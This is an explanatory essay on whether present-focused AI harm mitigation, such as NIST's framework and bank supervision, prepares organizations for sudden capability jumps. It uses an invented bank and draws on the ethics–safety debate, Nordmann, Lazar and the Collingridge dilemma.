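# Can Present-Focused AI Harm Mitigation Prepare Organizations for Capability Jumps They Decline to Forecast?

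## What do present-focused mitigation and capability jumps mean?

An organization practices present-focused harm mitigation when it finds, measures, fixes and monitors the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause or demonstrably can cause. Many organizations that work this way also decline to plan around predictions of what AI will be able to do next. This becomes a problem when there is a capability jump, which is a gain in what AI systems can do that happens faster than an organization can respond. People who disagree about whether such mitigation prepares an organization for a jump often mean different things by "jump" and "forecast".

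### The mitigation cycle in a bank

Imagine a bank that puts a language model on its website to answer questions about fees, cards and loans. The bank and its figures are invented, but the companies named below are real. A customer complains that the model promised a refund the bank does not give. American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks* describes a similar case at Air Canada, whose chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight, although the airline accepted such requests only before the flight.

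After the complaint, the bank has to measure the harm. Staff pull 2,000 past conversations about refunds and find a wrong answer in 60 of them, or 3%. They also work out how many customers acted on the wrong answer and what it cost them. Banks can get this step badly wrong. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union, drawing on what its members saw, disputed that calls were falling, and the bank reversed the cuts, ITPro reported.

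Engineers then make the model quote refund terms from the current price list and pass disputed cases to a person. They rerun the 60 failures, plus a fresh set of questions, to see whether the change worked. In a small real case, Virgin Money's old chatbot scolded a customer for using the bank's own name, which it treated as an insult. Fortune (2025) found that the bank's newer bot, Redi, did not repeat the error when given the same request. That is decent evidence that this fault is gone, but it doesn't show whether the bot has other faults that nobody has tried to trigger.

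After the fix, someone at the bank checks 500 conversations each week, and the problem goes back to the engineers if the error rate is above 1%. The bank records every failure in an incident log, with its date, cause, remedy and the number of customers affected, so that whoever changes the model next year can use the old failures as tests. The bank also has a legal reason to keep good records, because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer finance laws as the processes they replace (CFPB, 2023).

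### The NIST framework

The standard written version of this cycle is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It is voluntary, applies to any sector and divides the work into four functions. Under "map", an organization sets out what a system is for, who uses it and whom it might harm. Under "measure", it tests the system before release and tracks it afterwards. Under "manage", it chooses which risks to treat, treats them and recovers from incidents. Under "govern", which applies to all the other functions, it decides who is accountable, how much risk it will bear and who may switch a system off. The invented bank's sampling belongs under "measure", and its price-list fix and incident log belong under "manage".

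Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates from January 2023. It was still current in August 2026, when NIST said a revision was in progress. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which bears on capability jumps. NIST's page for the framework also lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure. Banks have their own adaptation, which the U.S. Treasury describes as a set of practical tools for judging AI uses. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 230 control objectives in it.

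The NIST framework is mostly present-focused. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the tasks under each function, includes an item that calls for estimating the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact from evidence such as expected use, past uses and public incident reports. A bank that follows the framework therefore already makes probability judgments about the system it is assessing. Other items call for tracking "unanticipated, and emergent" risks, procedures to recover from a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it, and the means to deactivate a system that misbehaves. No item calls for an estimate of what AI systems in general will be able to do a year from now. NIST tells users to keep mapping as capabilities evolve, which in practice means redoing the map after they change.

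In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic, in support of continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI (NIST, 2026). The case for constant updating is also strong on other grounds, but it does not establish how long each update takes.

### Capability jumps and response time

An organization's response time is the time from a new capability's appearance to a working countermeasure. In the bank's refund case, suppose the problem took three weeks to reach the right team, one week to measure, and four to fix and test, and approval took one more. The response time would be nine weeks, including any weeks before anyone at the bank noticed the problem.

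A capability gain is a jump for an organization if it makes existing safeguards inadequate before the organization can get new ones working, so the same gain can be a jump for one organization and not for another. Suppose some measured ability of AI systems doubles smoothly every six months. A bank that takes three months to respond will face systems about 40% more able than the ones it set out to counter, while a regulator that takes two years will face systems sixteen times as able. If both had built safeguards that could handle a doubling, only the regulator's would fail before it could respond, so only the regulator would face a jump. The definition applies whether or not measurements show that AI progress has been smooth.

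A model has no single fixed level of capability. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model over a given time. On that view, capability can rise without a new model, through more computing time per question, access to restricted data or hardware, or tools and software built around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. A bank that reassesses its risks only when its supplier ships a new model would miss such gains.

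It would also miss improvements in the AI tools other people use. A fraudster with a better voice-cloning tool may never touch the customer-service model. The bank could sample that model's conversations every week, find an error rate of 0.5%, and learn nothing about the calls to its phone line.

Capability, use and harm can each jump without the others. If the bank extends its model from 5% of customers to all of them and the error rate stays the same, wrong answers rise about twentyfold even though AI has not improved. Capability can jump without use if a developer keeps a much stronger model in its laboratory for months. Harm can jump alone if the bank dismisses the staff who used to catch the wrong answers. A sudden rise in incident log entries could therefore come from any of these changes, and the log could stay flat after a large gain in capability that nobody has yet used against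 the bank.

At very large scale, the distinction between use and capability becomes less clear, because wider use can itself produce new kinds of effects. Goemans and colleagues describe "diffusion effects", in which many AI systems acting at once produce results that no test of a single model would predict, such as a chain of failures among trading agents in financial markets.

### Three refusals

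A forecast is a claim about what will happen, by when or with what probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that a cloned voice will get past our telephone checks by the end of next year." A scenario is a description of a possible future that people use for planning without claiming it is likely. Anticipation means building the capacity to handle several possible futures.

Anticipation in this sense has roots in research on responsible innovation, where Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten made it one of four dimensions in 2013. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI tool drafted and Andrew Maynard edited, describes their idea as systematic thinking about consequences, including "what if" planning. It treats *AI 2027*, a narrative of very rapid AI progress by Daniel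 Kokotajlo and others, as a scenario that offers a plausible warning without claiming inevitability. Readers are tempted to take *AI 2027* for a forecast because its title includes a year.

An organization that says it does not forecast may be refusing to give dates or probabilities. It may be refusing to consider scenarios, or refusing to spend money on harms nobody has seen yet. People tend to run these refusals together, but an organization can make any one of them without the others. Consider how the bank's fraud team might deal with voice cloning:

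- The team will not say when a cloned voice will defeat its checks. It does spend an afternoon working out what the bank would do the morning after, and then pays for a second way of identifying callers. It has refused only dates and probabilities.
- The team estimates a 30% chance within a year and sets aside a reserve in proportion, but never works through what staff would do on the day. It has refused only scenarios.
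- The team gives the same estimate and writes out the scenario in detail, and the board declines to pay because it funds only losses already on the books. The bank has refused only the spending.

The mixed cases are just as easy to find. A bank may rehearse a scenario without assigning it a probability or a budget, or include a probability in a risk report and do nothing further. It may also keep twenty trained telephone agents and a tested off-switch so that it can survive losing its model for any reason, without having a particular date or scenario in mind.

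The last bank is making an implicit forecast. If the backup costs $1 million and would avert a $50 million loss, buying it on financial grounds makes sense only if the loss is at least 2% likely over the backup's life. But the purchase implies only this minimum, and the bank need not say when the loss would come, what would cause it, or whether the true probability is 3% or 60%. An organization can decline to publish a forecast and still hold rough beliefs about the future, and most that decline probably do.

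US bank supervision offers an example of preparing for new AI capabilities without predicting them. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. (The title follows a September executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI; see Dickey, *AI by any other name?*) *Super Intelligence* suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Examiners can apply these criteria without forecasting what next year's models will be able to do. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

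For the more consequential uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and keep operating, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm reads the framework as creating no new expectations or enforceable standards, so these steps are optional.

### Developers, deployers and regulators

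The bank discussed so far is a deployer, which means it takes a system that somebody else built and uses it on its own customers. Developers build the models, and regulators oversee developers, deployers, or both. The same gain in capability can be a jump for one group and routine for another, because they learn of it at different times and can do different things about it.

A developer sees test results before anyone outside does, and it can retrain a model, restrict access to it or hold back its release. But Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict all the ways people will use their models after release. A deployer knows its customers and its own weak points, and it can cut a system's permissions or put people back on the phones within hours, but it may first hear of a new capability on the day of release. Information also passes poorly between them. NIST's 2023 framework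 warns that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and that a deployer may not recognize that its use carries risks the developer never considered.

Regulators can compare many firms and compel some of them to act, but they usually move slowly. Even guidance without legal force takes time to write. NIST, which has no enforcement role here, published its generative AI profile eighteen months after the main framework. The OCC addresses this by treating its framework as a "living document" and updating it regularly. It is also not always clear who is responsible for responding. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

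Slow response matters because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge: a technology is easy to change while its harms are unknown and hard to change once they are clear. Suppose an organization runs the mitigation cycle well but does not forecast when new capabilities will arrive, and then a jump occurs. Which parts of its practice still work, which fail, and can it fix the failing parts without starting to forecast?

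## Why do some practitioners decline to forecast?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose work the letter cited, had written "Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Their angry reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), said that AI's harms are already here and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. They agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for watermarks on synthetic media, but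 said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those parts, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

People usually describe this dispute as AI ethics against AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis. AI ethics deals with the harms of present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while AI safety deals with what happens if AI becomes able to rival humanity for control. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the two camps are partly a caricature, since both want stronger regulation and distrust technology companies. It also identifies real disagreements. Safety researchers think uncontrollable AI is much more likely than ethics researchers do. They also tend to count everyone's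 interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give extra weight to people who already carry most of the burdens.

A bank's fraud team can decline to forecast without joining either camp, but most of the arguments it could give for declining come from the ethics side, and some are good.

### Scarce attention and the people already harmed

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a government can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and funders can take on only so many problems. They argue that if AI-driven extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects on workers will get less attention. Work on known harms, they think, does not weaken defenses against extinction in the same way and may strengthen them.

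Some practitioners also argue on moral grounds that people suffering now should be helped first. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). The signers of another 2023 letter, including Gebru, describe discrimination, harassment and surveillance that their own communities have already experienced (Free Press, *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*).

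The invented bank from the previous section knows which customers got a wrong answer about refunds, and it can pay them back. It cannot name anyone whom a fraudster with a cloned voice might rob next spring, but if the fraud happens, the victim's loss will matter as much as a refund does today. It is reasonable to give a future loss less weight because it is uncertain, but not because it comes later. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar point in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that risks from future systems might be morally more serious than those from current ones, and that it is irrational to dismiss that possibility without examining it.

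The claim that the damage runs only one way is weaker than it looks, because work on present harms can also displace preparation for new capabilities. If the bank's engineers spend all their hours on refund errors, nobody builds a second way of identifying callers. Richards and colleagues can give this problem little weight because they expect plenty of warning. They argue that an AI would need automated mines, factories and power plants, or control of weapons, before it could wipe out humanity, and that people could step in at each of these "checkpoints". That is reasonable for extinction by the routes they describe, but it doesn't help much with a better voice-cloning tool, which fraudsters could simply download. Warning signs also help only if someone is watching for them. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee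 agreed that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, but it also noted a lack of early-warning indicators for dangerous capabilities that might spread quickly.

Richards and colleagues write that people "can and should forecast AI developments in the near term", so a bank would be misreading their essay if it used it to justify not thinking about next year. They object to planning around distant forecasts because the unknowns multiply.

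### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether talk of future catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines with short lead texts, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks or all about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

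Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes ("capability"), how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. As expected, the existential-risk headlines raised the capability rating for existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time.

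| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

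Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The seventh, the impact rating in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The rating did not fall in Study 3, which repeated the question with more people. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

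The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about budgets. Richards and colleagues worry about regulators, funders and researchers, who have to divide limited staff and money between problems, which survey participants did not have to do. The experiments also didn't test the effects of seeing such headlines for years.

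Häggström explains why the effect on resources could go either way. AI safety's gain is AI ethics' loss if money and attention for AI's social consequences come from a fixed pool, but they may both gain if alarm about safety enlarges it. He reviews observational evidence that AI ethics received substantially more attention and resources during 2023, after the open letters, but concedes that too much else happened that year to identify the cause. For example, ChatGPT had been released only a few months before the letters appeared.

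Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, reports that nearly all the calls for the other camp to be quiet come from people in AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues describe complaints that people in AI safety dismiss ethics concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

Anyone trying to win public support also has a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI, whereas campaigns focused on extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. These findings are about persuading the public, which a bank's fraud team doesn't need to do to prepare for a new threat.

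### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. When a company says its product will transform the world, a critic who warns that it will ruin the world is still accepting the company's claim about the product's power, and spreading it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, describes tales of technological ruin as something people tell you when they are selling something. Bender similarly criticized the pause letter as "dripping with AI hype" in remarks reported by NDTV. She thought the danger was the concentration of power in human hands and had never been that AI was too powerful.

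As an example from before chatbots, Lazar cites Shoshana Zuboff's warning that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets of technology companies. He thinks she put too much trust in the people selling the ads and too little in research that found the ads had modest effects at most.

A bank encounters criti-hype when, for example, a vendor of fraud software says that cloned voices will beat every telephone check within a year and that only its product can help. The vendor would profit if the bank believed this, so the bank should ask for independent tests. But the vendor's motive doesn't make the claim false. If the bank's own staff can get past its telephone check with a cloned voice, the weakness is real regardless of who pointed it out.

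Lazar himself replies that a conditional statement, such as "if systems gain this ability, these consequences follow", cannot plausibly add to hype, because it doesn't say that the ability is coming. He is right in strict logic, but audiences tend to overlook the "if", a mistake that was the subject of a dispute about nanotechnology almost two decades earlier.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

In the mid-2000s, ethicists were debating what nanotechnology might mean for human beings, including indefinite life, brain implants and machines that read thoughts. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to how these debates began. Someone makes a reasonable conditional claim, that if science could conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounts to murder. Later this becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder. The "if" has dropped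 out, and people are now arguing about their duties in a world that nobody has shown to be possible. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional.

Extrapolating from past progress can hide the same step. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, some four years later. At a similar rate, according to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann answers that operating a spelling device by concentrating does not lead toward transmitting thoughts, because nobody knows whether a thought is the kind of thing that has a location in the brain. Meanwhile, surgeons were implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods, and few ethicists paid attention. He calls ethical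 concern a scarce resource and thinks his colleagues were wasting it.

Nordmann also accuses futurists of shifting the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replies that failing to rule something out is no reason to prepare for it. He prefers the way people dealt with global warming, first making sure the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it.

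Nordmann and Rip's follow-up, *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), adds a social mechanism that anticipates criti-hype. Philosophers who discuss a technology's ethics make its promises more credible, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for ethical debate. This counts against Lazar's reply about hype, since a philosopher who makes only conditional claims can still help a promoter by taking part in the debate.

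Nordmann is right that people sometimes start treating a hypothetical as a fact, and a risk committee can watch for this. Suppose a consultant writes on a slide, "if fraudsters can clone any voice from three seconds of audio, our phone line is finished", and the minutes record that the phone line is finished. The committee can keep the scenario and correct the error by putting the "if" back and assigning someone to check it, perhaps by trying a few cloning tools every quarter.

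Nordmann's filter for deciding which futures deserve attention is harder to defend, because judging a future incredible is itself a forecast. His list of overheated if-then claims includes the claim that growing machine agency will force changes to criminal law, alongside claims about immortality and building goods molecule by molecule. Machine agency did grow, whether or not the law should change in response. By 2025 Lazar was describing general-purpose models that could act more and more rationally in arbitrary domains. Bostrom's remark about 2050 has held up better than Nordmann's criticism of it, and an organization that applied the filter in 2007 would have dismissed the AI scenario along with the others.

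Nordmann and Rip admit that it is hard to know which predictions are plausible enough to act on, and that hardly anyone has an incentive to check. Armin Grunwald, writing later about the same debate, would accept speculation as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not call it applied ethics.

### Determinism and bad predictions

People who make predictions about a technology often assume that the technology alone determines the outcome. Philosophers call this technological determinism, and Lazar considers the charge of determinism the most compelling objection to early ethical work on AI. He finds this assumption in some arguments that superintelligent AI would end human life regardless of the world around it. He also finds it in more ordinary warnings. When capable language models appeared, some commentators expected synthetic content to destroy democratic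 institutions on its own, and earlier writers had expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers. Lazar writes that both cases turned out to be more complicated.

Stochastic Parrots rejects determinism by tracing harm to the acts of people and corporations, which other people can forbid or change. By the same reasoning, a cloned voice endangers the bank only to the extent that the bank accepts voices as proof of identity, so the fraud team learns little from a demonstration of the cloning tool until it looks at its own procedures.

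Lazar responds to determinism by predicting less. He proposes that people identify particular features of a system that make some harm more likely in a given setting, without saying how everything will turn out. He also limits this work to a "technological horizon", roughly the futures that people can understand from today's systems and institutions.

The bad record of prediction is a separate complaint, and Lazar grants most of it. He observes that futurists rarely hold themselves to account for what they said earlier. Yet the errors run in both directions. As recently as mid-2022, he recalls, many people thought that real competence with language would have to wait for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly able as a person. They were wrong because they expected too little. A plan that leaves out new capabilities amounts to a bet that none will matter before the next revision,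 and that bet can fail like any other. (How well forecasters of AI have done lately is a matter for a later section.)

Richards and colleagues reject planning around long-range forecasts, but they make such forecasts themselves when they call extinction by rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" that depends on economic structures unlikely to exist for the foreseeable future. Their comparison with asteroids has the same weakness. People can sensibly spend little on deflecting asteroids because they have a fair idea of how rarely large ones strike, but nobody has a comparable count for new AI capabilities.

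### Harms that can be tested and fixed

The most persuasive argument for a working organization is probably that it can test fixes for problems it has already found. When the bank found wrong answers in 3% of its refund conversations, it could change the system, rerun the old failures and see whether the rate fell. It can't do this for a fraud that hasn't happened, because it has no failures to rerun. Richards and colleagues say that researchers have documented known harms and proposed remedies, whereas guessing at a superintelligence's manipulation tactics gives a regulator nothing concrete to do. Vinsel wants scholars to choose their topics accordingly. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, an account of his 2024 essay of the same name, reports his complaint that critics of technology denounce present injustice and then study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

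Some tests can reveal both present harms and future risks. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A red team can check for toxic answers today and, in the same exercise, learn how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it holds. They add that a legislature with a law on present harms can amend it when new dangers appear, which is easier than starting from nothing. Legislatures may amend laws more slowly than this argument assumes, but it does show that present-focused work can remain useful later.

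Lazar goes further and argues that one of the best-known successes of AI ethics, the field that critics of speculation hold up as a model, came from anticipating harm. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions would discriminate if organizations deployed them carelessly. They proposed ways to reduce the bias and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. Lazar thinks the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that research might have feared, and he gives the warnings much of the credit.

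This is a good example, though it proves less than Lazar wants. He does not measure how much discrimination there would have been without the research, and nobody could observe that, so the credit he gives it is a judgment. More importantly, the researchers were mostly anticipating wider use of an ability that already existed, so they could test existing systems. Amazon's hiring algorithm, which Tokson and colleagues cite, needed no breakthrough to learn from past hiring records and mark women down. The research is still present-focused mitigation under the previous section's definition, because it deals with harms that systems demonstrably can cause. It shows that acting before harm becomes widespread can work, but not that anyone can do the same for a capability that does not exist yet.

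### Lazar's four conditions

Lazar does not want early ethical work on every technology. He thinks it is especially called for when four conditions hold:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
- The possible outcomes range widely, from very good to very bad.
- People have some means of influencing those outcomes in advance.

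Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he calls the one about the gap contentious. He cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the other side, who point out that research often takes a long time to become products, which would leave more room to wait and see. Lazar answers that the companies that conduct or fund frontier AI research already own or control computer systems that every sector depends on, so a new model can reach billions of people as an update. The research behind Google's search engine took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, but he notes that by 2010 a new method for predicting which ads people would click could go from a conference paper to 700 million Facebook users within months.

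Both sides may be right about different things. A hospital may take years to reorganize its work around a model, while a fraudster can use the same model on the day it comes out. The bank needs to know whether the gap between a model's release and its use is shorter than the bank's own response time, which was nine weeks in the refund case.

Whether the condition about influence is met also depends on a person's or organization's role. Lazar has designers in mind, and he contrasts them with ethicists of cloning, who can advise on whether an experiment should go ahead but cannot shape the experiment itself. A bank that rents a model has no say in how the developer trains it, but the bank does decide what the model may do with customers' accounts and what counts as proof of a caller's identity.

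None of the four conditions contains a date or a probability. A board could accept every complaint about hype, determinism and failed predictions, decline to predict when cloned voices will defeat its telephone checks, and still conclude that the conditions hold for its phone line. The complaints are strong objections to making a confident forecast or spending a large sum because of one, but much weaker objections to adding a second way of identifying callers, which would also stop a thief who had stolen a password.

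Only the argument from scarce attention counts against the second check, because the check costs money that could have gone to customers the bank has already wronged. A fraud manager who wants to delay it can reasonably say that the bank will know better what to build after the first attacks, but she would also have to show that the bank could still build it in time.

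## What does the Collingridge dilemma imply about waiting?

The fraud manager's case for waiting assumes that the bank will still be able to change its phone line cheaply once it knows more. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought such assumptions often failed. He set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

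A technology's effects are hard to know early on because they depend on how people use it, and few people are using it yet. Nobody could have counted wrong refund answers before the bank put its model on the website. The technology is hard to change later because it becomes entrenched as other people and systems adjust to it. Once the bank has closed a call center and told customers to use the chatbot, removing the chatbot means rebuilding the call center, and whoever runs or sells the chatbot will argue against removing it.

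On Collingridge's view, an organization can wait for evidence if it has kept the ability to act on it. He doubted that anyone could know enough about a technology early on, and he put more of his effort into keeping it easy to change later, when people would know more. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument, and that they are mainly interested in getting better information early.

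Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify and question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about timing fits AI badly. In Collingridge's account, an early stage in which change is easy comes before the late stage. But when a new model arrives as an update to a system that people already depend on, as Lazar described, the product is already entrenched when the new capability appears.

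### Seven remedies

Collingridge wanted technologies to be corrigible, meaning that people can find and reverse mistaken decisions about them quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling draw seven remedies from his work, and the most familiar is to keep options open. For example, a bank that can identify customers by voice, by a code sent to their phones, or in a branch could stop relying on voice right away.

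He also favored decisions that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the result is little worse than the right choice would have produced. If the bank's chatbot may only quote fees, the bank can refund a customer who got a wrong quote. A decision to let the chatbot send money abroad is much more sensitive to error, even if the chatbot makes the same number of mistakes.

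A related approach is to keep down the control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy after a decision proves wrong. Where nobody knows this cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them. Renting a model by the month is better in this respect than signing a five-year contract, even if the contract is cheaper per month.

Managing entrenchment means tracking what comes to depend on a technology, even after the technology is well established. The bank could require any department that connects its software to the model to show once a year that it can work for a day without the model.

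Collingridge's most direct attack on planning by forecast is his "hedging circle", which he illustrated with energy. Planners who fear a shortage make a generous forecast of electricity demand and build power stations to meet it. The extra supply encourages people to use more electricity, so the forecast looks correct. Because the planners count only a shortage as a costly error, another large power station always seems safer to them than energy efficiency or small local plants. To escape the circle, they would also have to count the cost of building too much. A bank could get into the same position by closing its phone lines because it expects customers to prefer the chatbot. Customers would then use the chatbot because they had no alternative, and their high usage would seem to confirm the bank's forecast.

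Another remedy is to reduce the dogmatism of experts. In the 1930s the leading authority on lead in the environment was a scientist named Kehoe, whose findings set a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, but he objected when one side had most of the money or when officials kept key facts secret.

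The last remedy is to avoid large, inflexible units. The warning signs are long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. Collingridge found them in tower blocks, irrigation schemes, the US space shuttle and nuclear power. The nuclear industry designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors before it had much operating experience with smaller ones, so a design mistake could be built into many plants before anyone found it.

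These remedies cost money. Large units are often cheaper to run, and a second way of identifying callers is a waste if nobody ever attacks the first. Collingridge thought flexibility was worth paying for because people would certainly make mistakes, even though they could not say which ones.

### Lindblom, Popper and a condition

Collingridge took much of this from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. By the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and rate every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought no one could do this for a complicated problem. Real officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and adjust it when they see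 the results. He called the textbook method "root" and the real one "branch". According to *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of University of Utah course notes on the article, people who use the branch method also work out what they value while they compare policies, rather than beforehand.

As Genus and Stirling explain, Lindblom's incrementalism combines small steps with continued objections and bargaining by the people a decision affects. Their involvement prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning.

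Collingridge took fallibilism, the view that people cannot avoid error, from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists make progress by exposing the faults in their theories. Collingridge applied this to policy and attacked what he called justificationism, the belief that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it in advance. That belief gives officials a reason to hide what they don't know. He also thought it misleading to reduce deep ignorance to a single probability. The bank's staff follow Popper's method on a small scale when they check 500 conversations each week for cases that show the model is unfit.

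Popper's method works well for theories because a physicist whose theory fails usually loses only the theory, but a failed technology can injure people, sometimes irreparably. Collingridge therefore qualified his advice. Genus and Stirling report that he thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. Because he favored small, correctable steps, his advice gives little support to anyone who wants to release a technology and deal with whatever happens.

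Genus and Stirling admit that the condition is awkward for problems such as climate change, which seem to demand large changes quickly. They also criticize Collingridge for not saying who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get a say against more powerful interests.

### Does a capability jump break the condition?

Collingridge's condition applies to the developer's decisions to build and release a model, and to the bank's earlier decision to accept voices as proof of identity. The bank can't meet the condition by refusing a capability jump, because the jump isn't its decision. Its decision to accept voices may have been easy to correct at the time, but a better cloning tool can make it much harder to correct in time, even if the bank has changed nothing.

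Suppose fraudsters take $20,000 in the first week after a new tool appears, and the bank needs nine weeks to respond, as it did in the refund case. The table shows the total loss if the weekly amount stays the same and if it doubles every week as more fraudsters get the tool.

| Response time | Loss if thefts stay steady | Loss if thefts double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | $180,000 | $10.2 million |
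| 4 weeks | $80,000 | $300,000 |

Responding five weeks sooner saves the bank $100,000 in the steady case and $9.9 million in the other. The bank makes the same mistake in both cases, but learning from it at the usual speed is tolerable only in the steady case.

Detection can be the longest part of the response time. Lung cancer from asbestos appeared about 20 years after workers breathed it in, so an employer who monitored their health carefully might have found nothing wrong for two decades. Fraud shows up much faster, but a customer may not notice a theft until the next monthly statement, and by then the fraud has been doubling for four weeks.

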